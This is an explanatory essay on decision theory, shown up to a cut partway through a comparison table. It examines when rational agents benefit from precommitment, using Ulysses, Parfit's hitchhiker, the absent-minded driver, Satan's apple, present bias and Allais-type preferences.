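# Do Rational Agents Need Precommitment?

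## What is precommitment, and what is claimed when it is called unnecessary?

Precommitment is any step an agent takes now that fixes, or makes more likely, a particular later choice of its own. The economists Thomas Schelling and Robert Strotz wrote about it in 1956, Schelling as a tactic in bargaining and Strotz as a way for people to cope with tastes they expect to change. Some philosophers and decision theorists have since held that an agent with a good method of deciding never has to precommit, because it will take the best action anyway when the time comes. Others hold that even an ideally rational agent can gain by precommitting, and that wanting to do so doesn't show a flaw in how it decides.

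The stock example is Ulysses. In Homer's *Odyssey* he must sail past an island where the Sirens lure sailors with their singing. He longs to hear them and fears what he will do when he does, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to resist if he tries to get free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out his problem as a tree with two points of choice:

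```
Before the island
├── Have the crew tie him to the mast → home to Ithaca, humiliated
└── Sail unbound
    └── On hearing the Sirens
        ├── Sail on → home to Ithaca, no humiliation
        └── Stay → life on the island
```

Before he sets out, Ulysses most wants to sail unbound and get home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, and his last is to live on the island. He also predicts that if he hears the song while free, he will want to stay.

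A *plan* (some authors write "policy") is a rule that assigns an action to every point of choice the agent might reach. Ulysses has three plans available: be tied to the mast, sail unbound and go on, or sail unbound and stay. A plan is judged *ex ante* if it is judged before the relevant events or information, and *ex post* if it is judged after them. Ulysses ranks sailing unbound and going on highest ex ante, but he would abandon that plan ex post, when he hears the song. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which the plan an agent ranks best beforehand differs from what it chooses when the time comes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states the opposite property: a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. "Choosable" means, roughly, that an agent who was sure of following the plan could rationally settle on it in advance. The principle assumes an agent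 who expects to choose rationally at every point, so Ulysses, who expects to fall under a spell, may not be a counterexample.

How Ulysses fares depends on how he plans. A *naive chooser* adopts the plan that now looks best without asking whether he will carry it out. Naive Ulysses gives the crew no order, sets off intending to sail straight home, and spends his life on the island, the outcome he ranked last. A *sophisticated chooser* predicts his own later choices and picks the best plan that he will in fact carry out. Sophisticated Ulysses assigns zero probability to sailing on if he is unbound, so he chooses to be tied to the mast rather than end up on the island. A *resolute chooser* adopts the best plan and keeps to it without being bound. Resolute Ulysses would hear the song unbound and sail on. Ulysses is a poor example of a resolute chooser, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia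 of Philosophy, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that he does not meet, because his attitudes themselves change.

Even the sophisticated Ulysses gets only his second-best outcome. He loses some dignity by being tied up, and other precommitments take money or effort. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) follows the philosopher Edward McClennen in concluding that sophisticated choosers will tend to do worse than agents whose preferences never reverse, because sophisticated choosers keep giving something up to restrain themselves. He adds that it would be better still not to need resoluteness either, and to use a decision method that gives the same answer whenever it is applied. Those who call precommitment unnecessary are aiming for such a method.

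### Four things people call precommitment

The word covers several devices, and they differ in what they leave for the later self to do.

Ulysses removes an option by having himself tied up. Once tied, he can rage, but he has nothing left to decide. In this sort of precommitment, called *binding*, the later self only carries out the plan. Binding doesn't require physical restraint. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, takes the term from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne and describes an agent who turns its future self into something like an automaton. (In Newcomb's Problem, someone has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on her forecast of what the agent will do.) When the time comes to act, such an agent carries out the plan without weighing its information and goals.

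A penalty, by contrast, leaves the tempting option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, each payday, prefers to spend the money on one more trifle. She signs up for a scheme that will start in a month, pay part of her wages into a fund, charge her heavily for withdrawals and require a month's notice to leave. She still decides each payday and can still withdraw the money, but she is now charged for doing so. A *step-by-step maximiser* is an agent that at each point takes the act with the highest expected utility given what it then knows and wants. Such an agent will leave the money in the fund if the penalty outweighs the temptation. Otherwise, it will pay the penalty and spend the rest.

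Mental resolutions can be strong or weak. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved a capacity for sticking to diets, so that once they make a resolution, they carry it out with no chance of reconsidering. Such a resolution is itself a way of binding oneself. The resolutions most people make are weaker. According to *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, someone who decides tonight to work on an assignment tomorrow has given herself one additional reason to do the work, which is that she wants to keep her commitments to herself. She will still have to decide tomorrow. The online discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough* is partly about whether someone who resolves to do the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide then whether to do them. One contributor answers that a person who has really precommitted does not even consider leaving them. That is true only of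 strong resolutions, so anyone whose argument relies on "simply resolving" has to make clear which kind they mean.

Finally, people say that an agent is precommitted when others can tell that it is the kind of agent that will act in a certain way. Strictly, this falls outside the definition, because the agent need not have taken any step. It has the same options as before, with the same payoffs, and has yet to decide. Its transparency changes how others treat it, above all a *predictor*, someone whose treatment of the agent depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. LessWrong calls this "effective" precommitment, in contrast to the "formal" kind, which involves a visible act such as handing over a deposit. The reasoning is that in a deterministic universe an agent is already committed to whatever it will do, and an observer who knew enough about the agent could work out what that is.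 *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) applies the idea: an agent that faces an accurate predictor can regard its own decision process as at least as transparent as a public promise, and so get the benefit of a promise without having to make one.

A precommitment device can fix what a person will do later and let others know what that will be. Ulysses needs only to fix his later act because, as Yudkowsky observes, his trouble is wholly self-generated. A purely mental resolution would be enough if he were capable of one. When another person has to rely on the commitment, a private resolution may not reassure her, however firm it is. Those who call precommitment unnecessary mostly have cases like this in mind, and they propose that a character others can see clearly can replace ropes and penalties.

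### What the best action is

Whether that proposal succeeds depends on what choosing well amounts to. Most parties to the dispute accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act $a$, for an agent that has observed $x$, as

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

The formula multiplies the utility $U(o_j)$ of each possible outcome $o_j$ by the probability that $o_j$ would come about if the agent did $a$, then adds up the results. The hooked arrow stands for "if", but the formula doesn't specify what kind of "if", and rival decision theories interpret it differently.

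*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) puts ordinary conditional probability there, $P(o_j \mid x, a)$, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent does $a$. The agent picks the act that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses $P(o_j \mid x, do(a))$, where $do(a)$ means imagining that the act is set to $a$, changing only what the act causes. The agent picks the act it expects to cause the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with someone who may pick up a \$1 bill or a \$100 bill. On the news that she took the \$1, one would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby buys \$1 bills for \$1,000. But if she took the \$1 with everything else unchanged, she would just be poorer.

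The gap becomes large when someone else's behaviour correlates with the agent's without the agent causing it. In another of their cases, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets \$1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets \$1,000. A lone defector gets \$1,001,000 and the lone cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason alike. Suppose the agent is certain that their choices will match. By EDT, cooperating is worth \$1,000,000 and defecting \$1,000, so she cooperates. By CDT she has to hold the twin's choice fixed. Let $q$ be the probability that the twin cooperates. Then cooperating is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$, while defecting is worth

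$$1{,}001{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000.$$

Whatever $q$ is, defecting comes out \$1,000 ahead, so she defects. So does the twin, and they leave with \$1,000 each.

### Three readings of "most profitable"

The disputed claim is that an agent with a good decision theory takes the most profitable action when the choice arrives, without preparing beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim for their own proposal, *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent picks the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting its effects wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. They write that such agents need no binding precommitments because "they can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". They call reliance on ad hoc precommitments inelegant, expensive and impractical.

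"Most profitable action" may mean the best act given the present facts, the act that the best plan prescribes, or the best output of the agent's procedure, counting every place where that output makes a difference.

A case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit separates the best act from the act the best plan prescribes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay \$1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would cost the agent the equivalent of \$1,000,000. Suppose that the driver errs one time in a hundred whichever kind of passenger she meets. Then the plan of paying has an ex ante value of

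$$0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990,$$

and the plan of promising and then not paying has a value of $0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -990{,}000$. The best plan is to pay, by a very wide margin. Now put the agent in the city, safe, beside the cash machine. Paying costs \$1,000 and gains her nothing further. The best act given the present facts is to walk away.

Ulysses's later act also differs from what his best plan calls for, but in his case the song has changed what he wants. The hitchhiker wants the same things throughout and has only learned that she is safe.

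In the desert, the best output and the best plan are both to pay, since the driver will usually rescue an agent whose procedure outputs "pay". They can differ in the twins' case. Suppose the agent could bind herself an hour early, out of her twin's sight. Binding herself to cooperate would have no effect on the twin, so if she judges plans by what they cause, the best plan is still to defect. The best output, however, is to cooperate, because the twin runs the same procedure and will reach the same result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formalises these differences. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must both switch from selecting a single act to selecting a decision rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed. On this analysis, FDT combines that shift with a different notion of causality.

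If "most profitable" means the best act given the present facts, the claim is easy to grant but doesn't help the hitchhiker. Any step-by-step maximiser takes that act without a ritual of precommitment, and the driver leaves it in the desert because he expects it not to pay once it reaches the city. If the phrase means the act that the best plan prescribes, the claim would save the hitchhiker's life, but it then needs an argument that someone already safe in the city should follow a plan she may never have adopted. Much of the quarrel comes from reading "she does better if she pays" in both ways, since it is true of her prospects in the desert but false once she is at the cash machine.

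Many causal decision theorists hold that agents should choose the best available act. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, holds that a choice can be rational even if most people who make it end up poorer than those who choose irrationally. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this view. Defenders of CDT with precommitment added, such as the contributor with the dishes, say that people's difficulty in precommitting is a fault in people, not in the theory. Defenders of resolute choice want agents to stick to good plans unaided, and Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalise or eliminate one's alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. Advocates of *updateless choice*, a close relative of functional decision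 theory, want an agent to follow the plan that looks best from its prior beliefs, even after it has learned more. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise in which the agent commits, as early as it can, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, and nobody has to call the resulting acts rational.

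## When is precommitment worth nothing?

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker's best act differs from the one her best plan prescribes. In most everyday decisions the two are the same, so a step-by-step maximiser has no use for precommitment because it will carry out the best plan anyway. A short proof shows when this holds. For each of the proof's assumptions, there is a kind of case where the assumption fails and precommitment might help.

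### The proof

Suppose an agent will learn exactly one of the facts $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and then act. A plan $s$ assigns an act $s_i$ to each $E_i$. Let $V_i(a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ once the agent has learned $E_i$. The ex ante value of the plan is then

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(E_i)\, V_i(s_i).$$

The act $s_3$ appears in the third term and nowhere else, and the probabilities $P(E_i)$ stay the same whatever the plan. So the agent can make each term as large as possible without disturbing the others:

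$$\max_s V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(E_i)\, \max_a V_i(a).$$

The right-hand side is what a step-by-step maximiser expects to get. Binding fixes some plan $s$ in advance, and no plan has a value above the maximum, so binding can't improve on this. If the agent has to give up anything to bind itself, it loses that amount.

The converse also holds. If a plan includes an inferior act at some $E_i$ with positive probability, replacing that act with a better one raises the plan's value by $P(E_i)$ times the difference in value between the two acts. The best plans are therefore exactly those that continue in the best way from every point the agent has some chance of reaching.

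*Backward induction* extends the argument to several stages. The agent starts with the last choices it might face, finds the best act at each, and treats the value of that act as the payoff for reaching that choice. It then does the same for the choices one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The agent has to predict its own later choices, but it can do that if it knows it will keep choosing well. In these cases naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers do equally well.

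Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state the general result, already well known, for agents with *perfect recall*, who at every point remember what they have learned and done. A plan is optimal for such an agent if and only if, at every point the agent reaches by following it, no other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff. The agent can test a whole plan by checking whether it could gain at any point by changing only its act there, and it makes no difference when the agent decides.

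### An example with numbers

A baker can rent a stall at a fair for \$400. She gives dry weather a probability of 0.6. On the morning of the fair, she will hear a forecast, which she trusts completely, and then bake a large or a small batch. She cares only about expected profit.

| Plan for the morning | Profit if dry, before the fee | Profit if wet, before the fee | Expected profit after the fee |
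|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch either way | \$900 | −\$500 | −\$60 |
| Small batch either way | \$400 | \$100 | −\$120 |
| Large if dry, small if wet | \$900 | \$100 | \$180 |
| Small if dry, large if wet | \$400 | −\$500 | −\$360 |

She reasons by backward induction, starting with the morning. If it is dry, she will bake the large batch, and if it is wet, the small one. The stall therefore has an expected value of $0.6 \times 900 + 0.4 \times 100 = 580$ dollars. This is more than the fee, so she rents it. She will follow the best plan without help, so paying a friend \$10 to hold her to it would only reduce her expected profit from \$180 to \$170.

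### Why free information never hurts such an agent

If the baker had to choose a batch before hearing the forecast, she could follow only the first two plans in the table. Both lose money, so she would stay at home. The forecast is therefore worth \$180 to her.

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967. Choosing an act without looking amounts to following a plan that prescribes the same act whatever the agent learns. The best such plan can't beat the best plan overall:

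$$\max_a \sum_i P(E_i)\, V_i(a) \;\le\; \sum_i P(E_i)\, \max_a V_i(a).$$

Looking before choosing has the same expected utility as choosing now only if one act is best whatever the agent might learn. Otherwise looking first is better. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes an agent more confident of something without settling it.

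One way to precommit is to arrange not to find something out, and Good's theorem implies that an agent who meets its conditions never gains by doing so. But the information must really be free. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false. Suppose a buyer asks an expert to value a painting, and the seller notices and raises the price. The buyer may then wish she had stayed ignorant, even if the expert charged nothing.

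### Hammond's argument for expected utility

So far the argument has assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. The economist Peter Hammond reasons in the opposite direction, from how an agent should behave in decision trees to expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, gave the original argument, and Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, presents it with three main axioms:

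- *Unrestricted domain*: the agent has a rule of behaviour that covers every finite decision tree.
- *Consistency*: the rule prescribes the same acts at a point of choice whether that point lies within a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- *Consequentialism*: if two trees offer the same range of lotteries over consequences, the agent's behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

Suppose an agent picks lottery $p$ over lottery $q$ when it has only those two options. In a larger tree, with probability $1-\alpha$ the agent gets a third lottery $r$, and with probability $\alpha$ it chooses between $p$ and $q$. By consistency, it still picks $p$. A different tree offers an immediate choice between the mixtures $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ and $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$. These are the same prospects as in the larger tree, so by consequentialism the agent must pick the mixture containing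 $p$.

That is the *independence axiom*, under which mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. If small changes in probability don't cause abrupt changes in behaviour, these results imply that the agent maximises expected utility. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) proves a version that holds in both directions and also covers events without given probabilities.

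How much this bears on precommitment depends on the axioms. Hammond calls consistency almost tautological, since an agent at a choice point faces only what is left of the tree. Consequentialism is more demanding, because it implies that choosing in advance and choosing on arrival must lead to the same results. That is close to assuming that precommitment is worthless. An agent whose preferences violate independence can reject either axiom. If it is a sophisticated chooser, it may get different results depending on when it chooses, which violates consequentialism. If it is a resolute chooser, it may stick to a plan at a point where it would have acted differently had the tree begun there, which violates consistency.

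Hammond's reply to the resolute chooser is that keeping or breaking a resolution can count among the consequences. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can always add consequences in this way, and that it has content only once we specify which consequences matter. So the theorem is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks that rational agents sometimes need to bind themselves. But it does show that an agent whose preferences violate independence must give up one of the three axioms in some finite tree.

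### What the proof assumes

The separability proof needs six assumptions.

| Assumption | Where the proof fails without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's utilities stay the same. | The later agent maximises a different $V_i$, so its choice may not give the largest term in the earlier agent's sum. |
| It has expected-utility preferences. | The value of a plan need not be a probability-weighted sum, so the best act in one branch can depend on what would have happened in another. |
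| It updates by *conditionalisation*: its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. | $P(E_i)V_i$, worked out with the later probabilities, need not equal that branch's contribution to the ex ante value. |
| It has perfect recall. | One choice can affect several terms, or occur twice on the same path, so the agent can't maximise the terms separately. |
| It faces finitely many choices. | Backward induction may have no last choice to start from, and there may be no best plan. |
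| Events and payoffs elsewhere don't depend on what it would do at this point. | Changing $s_i$ can change $P(E_i)$ or the other terms. |

The baker shows what can happen without conditionalisation. Suppose she hears a dry forecast and, out of habitual pessimism, still gives rain an even chance. She now values a large batch at \$200 and a small one at \$250, so she bakes the small one. If she foresees this when deciding about the stall, she expects to lose \$120 and stays at home. She would pay up to \$180 to have someone hold her to the best plan.

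Ulysses violates the first assumption, because the song changes what he wants. People with the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described violate the second. The hitchhiker violates the last one, because her chance of reaching the city depends on the driver's forecast of whether she would pay once there. $P(E_i)$ is 0.99 if she would pay and 0.01 if she wouldn't.

If we drop an assumption, precommitment is no longer guaranteed to be worthless, but it may still be worthless in a particular case. It can even do harm. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a decision problem involving a predictor in which an agent following one version of CDT does better by choosing one step at a time than by choosing a whole plan.

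Perfect recall and finitude can fail without any change of taste, and without a predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

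If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Let $p$ be his probability of continuing at each intersection. He ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$ and at home with probability $p(1-p)$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = p^2 + 4p(1-p) = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$.

Then he reaches an intersection. He knew that he would, and his preferences haven't changed, but he now has to ask which intersection it is. If he made the trip many times with $p = 2/3$, he would visit the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a probability of $3/5$ of being at the first. Suppose that whatever he now decides will govern both intersections. Continuing with probability $p$ is then worth

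$$\tfrac{3}{5}\left(4p - 3p^2\right) + \tfrac{2}{5}\left(p + 4(1-p)\right).$$

His plan of $p = 2/3$ is worth 1.6 by this formula, but $p = 1/3$ is worth 1.8, so he wants to change his plan. He can't settle on $1/3$ either, because if he had been driving with that probability, he would have to be more confident of being at the first intersection and would want to revise again. The only value he wouldn't want to revise is $p = 4/9$, which means exiting with probability $5/9$. Judged from the bar, that is worth only $32/27$, or about 1.19.

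The proof doesn't apply because his choice of $p$ takes effect at both intersections on the way to the motel, which produces the $p^2$. His chances of visiting the two intersections are 1 and $p$, which add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities $P(E_i)$ of facts when he will learn exactly one of them. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, standard decision theory also requires states of the world that don't depend on the agent's act, and whether he is at the second intersection depends on what he does at the first.

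In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that he controls only what he does at the intersection where he is, and should take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he expects to exit with probability $1/3$ at the other intersection, as planned. Exiting now is worth $\tfrac{3}{5}\times 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = 2$ from the first intersection and 1 from the second, so its expected value is $\tfrac{3}{5}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = 1.6$. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

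Gilboa (1997) reaches the same answer in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* by treating the driver as two agents, either of whom might come to an intersection first. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its payoff is 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't tell which agent he is supposed to be. Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver at one intersection can't control what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return why he should assume that he would change his mind at only one intersection when he faces identical circumstances at both.

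The disagreement resembles the one about psychological twins. CDT holds the twin's choice fixed, and Aumann and colleagues likewise hold fixed the driver's choice at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein think that both ways of reasoning have some appeal and that neither is always valid. But they call commitment to the plan that is best at the outset "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so the dispute is mostly about whether the driver can justify keeping to that plan once he is on the road.

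The value of binding himself depends on the answer. If his new decision would govern both intersections, he ends up with $p = 4/9$, and a gadget fitted at the bar to make the random choice for him would be worth up to $4/3 - 32/27 = 4/27$. If Aumann and colleagues are right, the gadget is worth nothing to a driver who has settled on the best plan. He still needs a plan because, as they grant, an absent-minded driver can coordinate his two choices only before he sets out.

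### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an agent who remembers everything and still ends up badly off. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may keep what she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) gives the first piece a value of $1/2$ to Eve, the second $1/4$, the third $1/8$ and so on, and gives expulsion a value of $-10$.

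Suppose Eve is sure that whether she takes one piece doesn't affect which others she takes. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will lose 10 even if she refuses the first piece. If she is going to take only finitely many others, adding the first piece won't make her lose 10. Either way, she gains $1/2$ by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1, which leaves her with $1 - 10 = -9$. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece.

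Backward induction can't help, since there is no last piece to start from. There is no best plan either. Taking the first $n$ pieces is worth $1 - 1/2^n$, so for any finite number she could do slightly better by taking one more. These values approach 1, but taking every piece is worth $-9$. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper about the case, calls this kind of jump "discontinuity at infinity".

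Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which Eve chooses all her pieces at once. In that version, they argue, she isn't rationally required to take a piece merely because taking it is better whatever she does about the others. She can choose some large finite number of pieces. When the offers come one by one, she could resolve to stop after a million pieces, but unless the resolution binds her, she will still have good reason to take piece 1,000,001. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if her choices don't influence one another, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite row of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve about one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to recommend taking piece 37.

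Being able to bind herself to take only the first ten pieces would be worth almost 10 to her, because she would get $1 - 1/1024$ instead of $-9$. But the binding would have to be very reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that if she had even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each later piece, such as one in ten million, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

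Declaring that decision theory doesn't apply to infinite cases would avoid the problem, but Arntzenius and colleagues call that a "craven line of retreat" and would adopt it only as a last resort. However, Eve's case gives no reason to want binding when the number of offers is finite, even if the penalty depends on how many pieces she takes. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces, and she must leave the Garden if she takes more than 100. She will take the first 100, which are the largest, and then refuse the next, because taking it would force her to leave. In the infinite version, no single piece determines whether she stays.

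## Is the need for precommitment a symptom of unstable preferences?

Most people who precommit are like Ulysses and expect to want something different later, whereas Eve and the absent-minded driver want the same things throughout. Changing preferences explain much of the need for precommitment, but some agents would pay to bind themselves even though their preferences never change. If changing preferences explained every case, anyone who felt a need to precommit would have a fault in her preferences, and her method of deciding could be perfectly sound.

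### Present bias

Someone who gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to whatever happens on any later day can change her mind without learning anything new. On day 0, \$100 on day 10 is worth \$50 to her and \$150 on day 11 is worth \$75, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 10, the \$100 is immediate and counts in full, while the \$150 still counts as \$75, so she takes the \$100.

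If she foresees this on day 0, she will pay up to $75 - 50 = 25$ dollars for a device that makes her wait. She does not discount the payment because she makes it that day.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when this happens. He considered a person who, at time $\tau$, values a plan of consumption $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\; u[C(t), t]\; dt.$$

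Here $u$ is the utility of what the person consumes at time $t$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far $t$ is from the present. The calendar date can matter too, but only through $u$. In Strotz's example, a person may enjoy a glass of champagne more on his birthday than on another day. That preference doesn't make his plans inconsistent over time, because the date of his birthday is fixed, whereas the weight $\lambda$ on a given date changes as that date gets closer.

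He proved that such a person will always confirm her earlier plan if and only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, which means discounting the future at a constant rate. The agent choosing between the \$100 and the \$150 compares them using the weight of day 11 relative to day 10. This ratio is 1 on day 0, when both days lie in the future, and $1/2$ on day 10. With constant-rate discounting, the ratio is $k$ on either day, so she always chooses to wait if $150k > 100$ and to take the \$100 if $150k < 100$.

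So impatience alone doesn't give an agent a reason to bind herself. Someone who halves the value of a reward for every day of delay is far less patient than the agent in the example. She will take the \$100 on day 10, but as she had planned to, so she would pay nothing for a device that stopped her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that humans and other animals often discount in ways that produce reversals, preferring the larger reward when both are far off and the smaller one when it is close.

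Strotz saw nothing irrational in paying to prevent a reversal, or in later trying to escape the arrangement. He thought people paid to prevent reversals all the time. They put money into Christmas Clubs, savings schemes whose low returns were hard to justify on other grounds, and he took his own salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people didn't do this more, and his explanation was that people who are uncertain what they will want, or what opportunities they will have, also pay to keep their options open.

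It isn't obvious why the agent's ranking on day 0 should prevail over her ranking on day 10. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and concluded that respecting a consumer's wishes has no clear meaning when those wishes conflict across time. As a practical rule, though, he suggested trusting people's choices among dates that are all some way off. He would let someone in the 1950s fix how much to spend in 1960 and in 1970, provided that the arrangement didn't start for a couple of years. By this rule the day-0 ranking has the better claim because neither sum is close enough to tempt her on day 0, not because that ranking came first.

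The same behaviour can also be explained without assuming that preferences change. Gul and Pesendorfer extend their earlier model of self-control to account for the experimental reversals with dynamically consistent preferences. In such models, a tempting option can make a person worse off merely by being available, because resisting it takes effort. A person who always wants the same things may then pay to have the option removed. Someone who locks away the biscuits may expect to change her mind about them, or may only want to avoid the effort of refusing.

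### Preferences that are stable but violate expected utility

Shefrin (2025) explains that economists use "dynamic inconsistency" for both repeatedly putting things off and abandoning plans about which risks to accept. Someone can abandon a plan about risks without any change in preferences, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a four-gamble version of Allais's problem.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning it |
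|---|---|---|
| A | \$2,500 | 33/34 |
| B | \$2,400 | certain |
| C | \$2,500 | 33/100 |
| D | \$2,400 | 34/100 |

Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. Preferring B to A then means that

$$u(2400) > \tfrac{33}{34}\, u(2500).$$

Multiplying both sides by $34/100$ gives $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, so D is better than C. Gamble C is a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B.

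Suppose someone with these preferences would pay a penny to act on either of them. At noon, an experimenter rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and she gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05 the experimenter looks at a switch. If it is set to Y, she gets \$2,400. If it is set to X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her \$2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y.

Before noon she is choosing between C and D, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If she survives the first roll, she is choosing between A and B, so she pays another penny to move it back. She has lost two cents and the switch is where it started. If the first roll ends the game, she has spent a penny for nothing. Either way, she would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

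Her ranking of the four gambles is the same at 12:05 as it was before noon, and she would still choose C over D if offered them. But those gambles are no longer available, because her survival has turned C into A and D into B. The separability proof doesn't apply to her, since it assumes expected-utility preferences.

If she is sophisticated, she will predict that she would move the switch back, so she will leave it at Y. That saves her both pennies but leaves her with D, which she likes less than C. If moving the switch before noon also jammed it, she would gladly pay the penny. She has the same reason to want to bind herself as the agent with the \$100 and the \$150, even though she has no bias towards the present.

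Preferences can also be stable and still form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with 1,001 settings that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting for \$10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet he would rather be at setting 0 than at setting 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. He would benefit greatly from a lock that stopped him at a modest setting.

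Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that someone in his position needs a lock, or even a plan. They compare him to a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents her from finishing, but she has to stop at some point, which she needn't have fixed beforehand. They think it is enough for her to pass up, on some occasion, what would be best at that moment. This helps when many stopping points would do, but it helps less at 12:05, when the agent has only one choice left and must decide one way or the other.

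### McClennen's case for resolute choice

McClennen examined choosers with Allais's preferences in a slightly larger tree, which adds a safe way out at the start. Lotito works through this tree in detail in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

```
Start
├── Take the way out → 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1
└── Play on
    ├── 66% chance → nothing
    └── 34% chance → a choice
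        ├── Take $2,400 for certain
        └── Gamble: 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
```

At the start, the agent most wants to play on and then gamble, which amounts to gamble C. Her second choice is the way out. Her last choice is to play on and then take the \$2,400, which amounts to gamble D, because the way out offers a dollar more at the same odds. But if she reaches the later choice, she will prefer the \$2,400 to the gamble.

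| Chooser | What she does | Rank of the result, judged at the start | Condition she violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plays on, meaning to gamble, then takes the \$2,400 | Last | Dynamic consistency: carry out the plan adopted |
| Sophisticated | Takes the way out | Second | Coincidence: rank plans the same whether choosing a whole plan at once or one step at a time |
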